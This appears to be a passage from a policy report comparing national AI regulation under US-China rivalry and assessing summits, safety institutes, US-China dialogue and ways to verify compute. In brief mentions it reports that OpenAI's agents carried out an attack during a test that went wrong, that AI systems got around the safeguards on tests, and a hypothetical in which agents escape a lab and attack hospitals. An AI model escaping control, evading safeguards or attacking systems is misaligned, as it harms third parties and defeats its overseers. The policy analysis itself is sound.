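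The accord's language about hacking clearly reflects the incidents. Its provisions for outside evaluators and internal checks also resemble what the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, but the accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord leaves open whether its promises will later become law, and the signatories agreed to keep them either way.

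Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord's text is consistent with both descriptions. The incidents made some response necessary. The administration's opposition to regulation, which it justifies partly by the race, helps explain why that response was voluntary.

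Trump's position kept changing after that. By October 2 he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In early November he said he did not mind "guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in "Trump warns against robust regulations". He had become more willing to admit that AI was dangerous, but he still treated China's progress as a limit on what he would do about it.

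### Does China fit the picture of a rival without restraint?

China had binding rules for AI before any US state had them for frontier models. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the government. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services.

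These rules require companies to test their models and label their output. Under a 2024 technical standard that guides the assessments, a company tests its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with hidden marks in the file's data and, in many cases, visible marks. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including a reminder to users after two hours of continuous use.

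A Chinese company therefore needs something close to permission before it opens a chatbot to the public. No American federal law requires this. Trump's claim that China does nothing to stand in the way of AI is wrong about these products. Chinese developers came within months of the most capable American models under these rules, which is evidence against the idea that any check before release would keep a company from competing.

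But most of the rules protect the government's control over information, and many of the 31 risks concern banned political content, discrimination or violations of privacy. China has no compute threshold and no law requiring developers to show that their strongest models cannot escape control. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos Preview and use it internally without registering it. Officials have discussed loss of control in a national safety framework, but the framework is not binding.

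Chinese officials have also loosened rules in ways that fit the theory of competing governments. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it added the exemption for internal development. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Possible reasons include American competition, complaints from Chinese companies, and the government's wish for economic growth. The last two would exist without an American rival.

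In the most recent proposal, published on October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would make it harder for foreigners to copy Chinese methods, but they would not slow research at Chinese laboratories.

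China restricts what AI tells its citizens and, increasingly, what its companies export, but it leaves the development of powerful models mostly free. Its chatbot rules are little evidence of whether it would match an American limit on frontier research, though they do show that the government can enforce demanding duties on its AI companies when it wants to.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Countries without a leading AI developer have made quite different choices. Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That June it reported a further delay of at least a year so that ministers could write a broader bill that also covered copyright. Britain has a much smaller market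 than the EU, so it has less power to make American companies comply and more reason to court them. But the copyright dispute between AI companies and artists would have complicated any bill.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that mainly promotes research and use. The law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but not fine them. Japanese officials said the country was behind in developing and using AI and wanted to catch up, so competition explains this choice well.

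South Korea had similar ambitions but copied much of the structure of the EU's law. Its own law is less strict, with a higher compute threshold and far smaller fines, so both predictions were partly right. Rules have also spread within the United States, where New York adopted California's thresholds.

### How much rivalry explains

Officials mentioned foreign competition in most of these decisions, but nearly all of the decisions also had another plausible cause.

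| Decision | What competition could explain | Other likely causes | Result for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay of high-risk rules | Its length, and the relief for European industry | Missing standards, lobbying, tariff threats | Model duties stayed on schedule |
| Revocation of Biden's order | The language about dominance | A Republican promise from 2024 | Federal reporting duty ended |
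| Attempts to override state laws | The urgency | Cost of conflicting laws, lobbying, objections to "bias" | State frontier laws survived |
| Cut from 90 to 30 days of early access | Trump's stated reason for rejecting the draft | Lobbying | Shorter voluntary review |
| White House Accord | Why it was voluntary | The 2026 incidents, general dislike of regulation | Promises without penalties |
| China's exemption for internal development | The wish to keep up | Industry complaints, economic growth | Research left mostly free |
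| Britain's delayed bill | The wish to attract companies | Copyright, relations with Washington | No binding duties from the promised bill |

Lobbying is the hardest cause to separate from rivalry. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against AI rules it considered harmful. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The group argues that such rules would help China. If a politician votes against a rule and mentions China, the cause could be the group's money, a sincere fear of losing the race, or both.

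The timing of events in 2026 is weak evidence that rivalry was not the main influence on American lawmakers. If it had been, their interest in new duties should have dropped after July 16, when Kimi K3 nearly closed the gap with the American frontier. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a week later, and Congress became more interested in regulation over the following two months. During those months the public also learned about the Hugging Face attack and heard warnings from AI companies' own employees. That alarming accident had more visible influence on Congress than the close rival did, though not enough to get a bill passed.

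The federal system explains much of the rest, because state legislators can respond to voters who are worried about AI without being responsible for foreign policy, while a president has to answer for America's position against China. The European Commission can enforce rules on models that mostly come from American developers. So far, the governments most willing to put binding duties on frontier developers have been those with the least responsibility for winning the race.

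This comparison probably understates the effect of rivalry, because it covers only rules that somebody proposed. An official who expects the president to reject a 90-day review may never draft one, and a legislator may leave out a waiting period to avoid a fight about China. Nobody can count these omissions, but they may be one reason the laws in force require reports and tests, while limits on research appear only in proposals.

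Rivalry has also led governments to add rules, such as American chip controls and China's draft export controls. Both governments have been much quicker to restrict what a rival can obtain than what their own laboratories can build.

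## Whether international coordination has changed national choices

The countries with the most at stake in the race have put the fewest limits on their own developers, so an agreement between them could matter a great deal. Governments have held four world summits on AI since 2023, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026. But coordination has moderated a national choice only if it led a government to do something it would probably not have done alone.

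Many signatures on international AI agreements don't show that coordination changed a government's choices. When France joins a promise that developers will test their strongest models, for example, it promises something the EU AI Act already requires. Better evidence would be a government reversing its position, accepting a real disadvantage, or holding back because another government had agreed to do the same.

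Coordination can mean sharing information, exchanging promises that nobody enforces, or accepting binding limits that someone checks. Shared information may persuade a government that a danger is real, and breaking a public promise can embarrass it. But a government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to hold back unless it can check that the rival is keeping to a limit.

International coordination has changed national choices on chip policy. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China after the United States pressed them to. The Dutch restrictions closed part of a large market to ASML, one of the country's most valuable companies, and the Dutch government had little reason to do that on its own. So governments can change each other's AI policy, but these three agreed to hold back a rival, and no AI laboratory in their own countries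 had to slow down.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no duties. The summit did not cause President Biden's order on large training runs, which he had signed two days earlier, or the EU's AI Act, which the EU had been working on since 2021.

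The summit probably led governments to create teams that can test models sooner than they otherwise would have. Britain turned an existing task force into the first national AI safety institute, and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, announced an American one in London on the day the summit opened. Britain would likely have built its institute anyway, but the timing suggests that the summit contributed to the American one.

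At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, with thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the research group METR counted 12 companies that had published such frameworks. All 12 were among the 20 signatories, so 60% of the signatories had kept at least their promise to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the summit could have prompted at most nine. Several of the nine, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, came out in the days before the deadline, which is good evidence that the promise mattered. But xAI's framework was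 only a draft, and none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) was on METR's list.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. No government was responsible for checking whether a company stopped at its own thresholds, and Anthropic later weakened its promise to pause. The commitments did help indirectly, because California could require large developers to publish frameworks in 2025 knowing that most already had one.

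The Paris summit of February 2025 was less successful, because the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, did sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. If Britain delayed its AI bill that month partly to stay in line with the United States, then American policy did change British AI rules, but toward less regulation.

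In February 2026, more than 80 countries and organizations, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi. It was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Because it required so little, the United States could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

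The word "safety" also disappeared from the meetings' names after the first, the AI Safety Summit. Host governments called the next three the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit.

### Testing the same models

The safety institutes have done more practical work than the summits that encouraged them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU's AI Office as the founders of an international network of institutes. China was not among them, although it had committed in a Communist Party document to setting up its own institute.

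For its first joint exercise, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. This is a serious problem for any future agreement with a capability threshold, because governments would first need to agree on how to test for it. If American testers gave a model 100 tries at a hacking task and Chinese testers gave it five, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether it had crossed the threshold.

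The British and American institutes also jointly tested models by Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and jointly examined China's Kimi K3 in 2026. Findings such as Kimi's weakness at hacking could ease the pressure to race by showing officials that they have more time than they feared, but only if officials act on them.

This work continued after a change of American president, though again with less mention of safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

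### A convention and a scientific panel

One international agreement on AI does create legal obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Countries that ratify it must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and they can exclude national security. The convention sets no limit on training and has no separate category for frontier models. It changed little for EU members because the EU already had a stricter law.

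The United Nations has focused on providing information. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize the evidence on AI, along with a yearly dialogue for governments. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policies in its reports. Even so, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, the United States voted against them.

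Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" that on November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Guterres can't require countries to do this, and a framework that left out the two countries with the leading developers would restrain little frontier training.

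### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. American policy already required this, so the agreement required no change from the United States.

Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither side's account of the summit had explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The talks planned for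 September would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi came to Washington late that month. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Ten days earlier, however, Trump had described Xi as unwilling to stand in AI's way. The leaders signed no formal agreement on AI, but their governments announced a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The quoted passages do not commit either country to limit what its developers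 train or release.

This two-way channel was a product of coordination, since no government could have set it up alone, and it could be useful. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American hospitals, American officials might mistake the break-ins for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But Beijing could send that message only after the laboratory knew what its agents had done. OpenAI did not recognize its own agents in the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack peaked. With monitoring that slow, a hotline could have gone unused during the week when it was most needed.

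Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety a week after the September announcement. He met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19. The two agreed to set "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

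Little of the US-China agreement on military AI appeared in writing. Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording covers more than weapons but is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

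The wording matters because "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a list of 500 in a minute. The 2024 sentence was narrower, but both governments published it, so each can hold the other to the same wording.

The talks did not soften the competition either. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, and China had proposed its own export controls on AI a month earlier.

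### Smaller countries ask for more and settle for less

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, tried to organize the countries that use frontier models but don't build them. They issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards on tests. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, the signatories represented 21 countries and the European Commission. They wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

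Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. It includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, which were not on the first list, and no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

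The governments and companies that signed agreed to:

- work on a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks
- publish the results of their tests, except sensitive ones, in a standard format
- share timely warnings about serious incidents
- give employees and others a confidential way to report dangers

The companies also promised to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That promise would cover the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI, one of the companies that signed. But they promised to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice. A company that already lets outsiders test its models could keep this second promise without changing anything.

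The later text left out mandatory testing and an oversight body, both of which were in the September text. Its signatories agreed only to explore whether a new international mechanism would help. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands supported both texts, so they had probably not lost interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would sign only a text with weaker demands.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Bessent took part in the meeting. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it had no means of enforcement.

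Google signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. LaCasse explains in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that these ten voluntary principles for responsible development grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III. There are now so many sets of promises that companies can choose the ones that suit them.

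### What one country can check about another

Governments that want to limit each other's frontier training can already learn a good deal about chips and large data centers, but much less about what the chips are used for.

| What a government wants to know | What it could use today | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a rival has | Sales and shipping records | Smuggled chips and the rival's own production |
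| Where the chips are | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use | Small or disguised sites |
| Whether a site is training a model | Electricity and network data, if the operator cooperates | Training made to look like other work, or split among sites |
| How much compute a run used | The developer's own figures | False figures |
| What researchers have discovered | Publications and spying | Most unpublished methods |

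Chips are the easiest place to start because so few companies make them. Belfield finds that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while each of the specialized goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they regulate frontier training to an agreed standard. This would give countries a reason to comply, but China would have less reason as its own chip industry improves.

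Larger data centers are harder to hide. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. Belfield estimated that a very large training run could need five gigawatts by 2030, about as much as a city of a million people. However, training BLOOM, an older model, used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is what a little over a hundred American homes use.

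How hard a treaty is to police depends largely on how low it sets its limit on training compute. BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 2.6 times as much. With BLOOM's chips and schedule, a run at that limit would draw roughly 400 kilowatts, and newer chips would need less. Satellites could find the largest American and Chinese sites, but they have little chance of picking out a building that uses so little power among ordinary offices and factories.

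Even at a known site, an inspector has to distinguish training from other work. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work. The software would also raise many false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only 16% of its alarms would be real.

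IFP describes several ways to check a rival's compliance without seeing its secrets. Meters at a data center could record power draw and little else. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of computing jobs to see whether the results matched what the operator had declared. If an operator lied about 1% of its jobs, checking 300 of them would give a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. Sampling works only on declared jobs and data centers, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for secret ones.

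The most direct solution is a chip that counts its own operations. In one design, 10,000 security blocks would each let the chip run only while it had permission. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. H100s already have counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and an owner determined to cheat could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

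Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and concluded that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. He argues that a treaty needs chips that reveal tampering and should not wait for chips that nobody can tamper with, much as nuclear inspectors use seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are more optimistic in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They argue that credible ways to enforce a pause already exist, but they too accept that some of the hardware needs more work.

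Verification is also politically difficult. A military that uses the same data centers as an AI company may refuse to let foreign inspectors in, even if the company is obeying every rule. IFP thinks a reliable agreement made today would probably need measures as intrusive as large-scale inspections or shutting data centers down. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on better technical methods of verification.

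### The 1963 test ban

Nuclear testing shows how much verification can matter. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of them has tested a nuclear weapon in those places since. They had also wanted to ban underground tests, but these are easier to confuse with earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The treaty therefore covered only tests that could be detected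 without inspections.

The treaty is a case in which coordination changed national choices. In June 1963 President Kennedy had promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and the treaty turned this conditional promise into a lasting commitment. It held because cheating was easy to notice. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris across borders, and according to IFP, an American research program called Project Vela developed ways to monitor Soviet compliance. The treaty also did little to restrict weapons development, because designers could keep testing underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. Public fear of fallout gave leaders a further reason to sign.

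AI differs from nuclear testing most in how hard violations are to detect. A training run leaves no debris, and an illegal run can look much like a legal one. An almost equally important difference is that a real limit on frontier training would restrain the work that companies and governments most want to do, whereas the test ban mostly moved testing underground. An AI treaty could fail in a similar way if it banned only huge training runs, because laboratories could put their effort into better methods and smaller sites, and their models might keep improving.

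The comparison offers some encouragement about countries that refuse to join. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the three original parties still complied because neither country was close to overtaking them. An AI agreement between the United States and China could similarly survive without smaller countries, as long as none of them was close behind.

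### Empty words, or groundwork?

On a skeptical reading, governments have mostly agreed to things that did not require them to give anything up. The American and Chinese presidents have announced dialogues and guardrails while their governments tightened controls on each other. No summit has produced a limit on what a laboratory may train. The strongest laws, in the EU and California, came from legislatures that did not wait for other governments. Companies did publish safety frameworks because of promises they made at the Seoul summit, but they can rewrite those frameworks.

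Supporters of these talks reply that binding limits usually come late. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis, rather than the hotline, had pushed both governments toward the treaty, but officials who were used to communicating could act quickly when the chance came. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Amodei welcomed the incident channel too, even though he wants to keep the chip controls.

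The groundwork argument is most convincing for technical work. Two governments cannot enforce a threshold until they measure models in the same way, and the institutes have begun to learn how to do that. IFP proposes using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capability and prepare ways to check them. China is outside the network of institutes, so the dialogue is the more obvious place to start.

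Government spending on verification research may be better evidence of intentions than signed agreements. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster of chips for testing prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, less than many companies spend on a single frontier training run. If governments were seriously preparing for limits, far more than 50 people would be working on verification. The small number supports the skeptics for now, though a single budget could raise it.

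Guterres wants a framework by November 2027, but on the schedule Ansari cites, chips that can securely count their own operations would not be widespread before about mid-2032, even if companies started designing them now. An agreement on Guterres's timetable would therefore have to rely on declared data centers, visiting inspectors and intelligence agencies.
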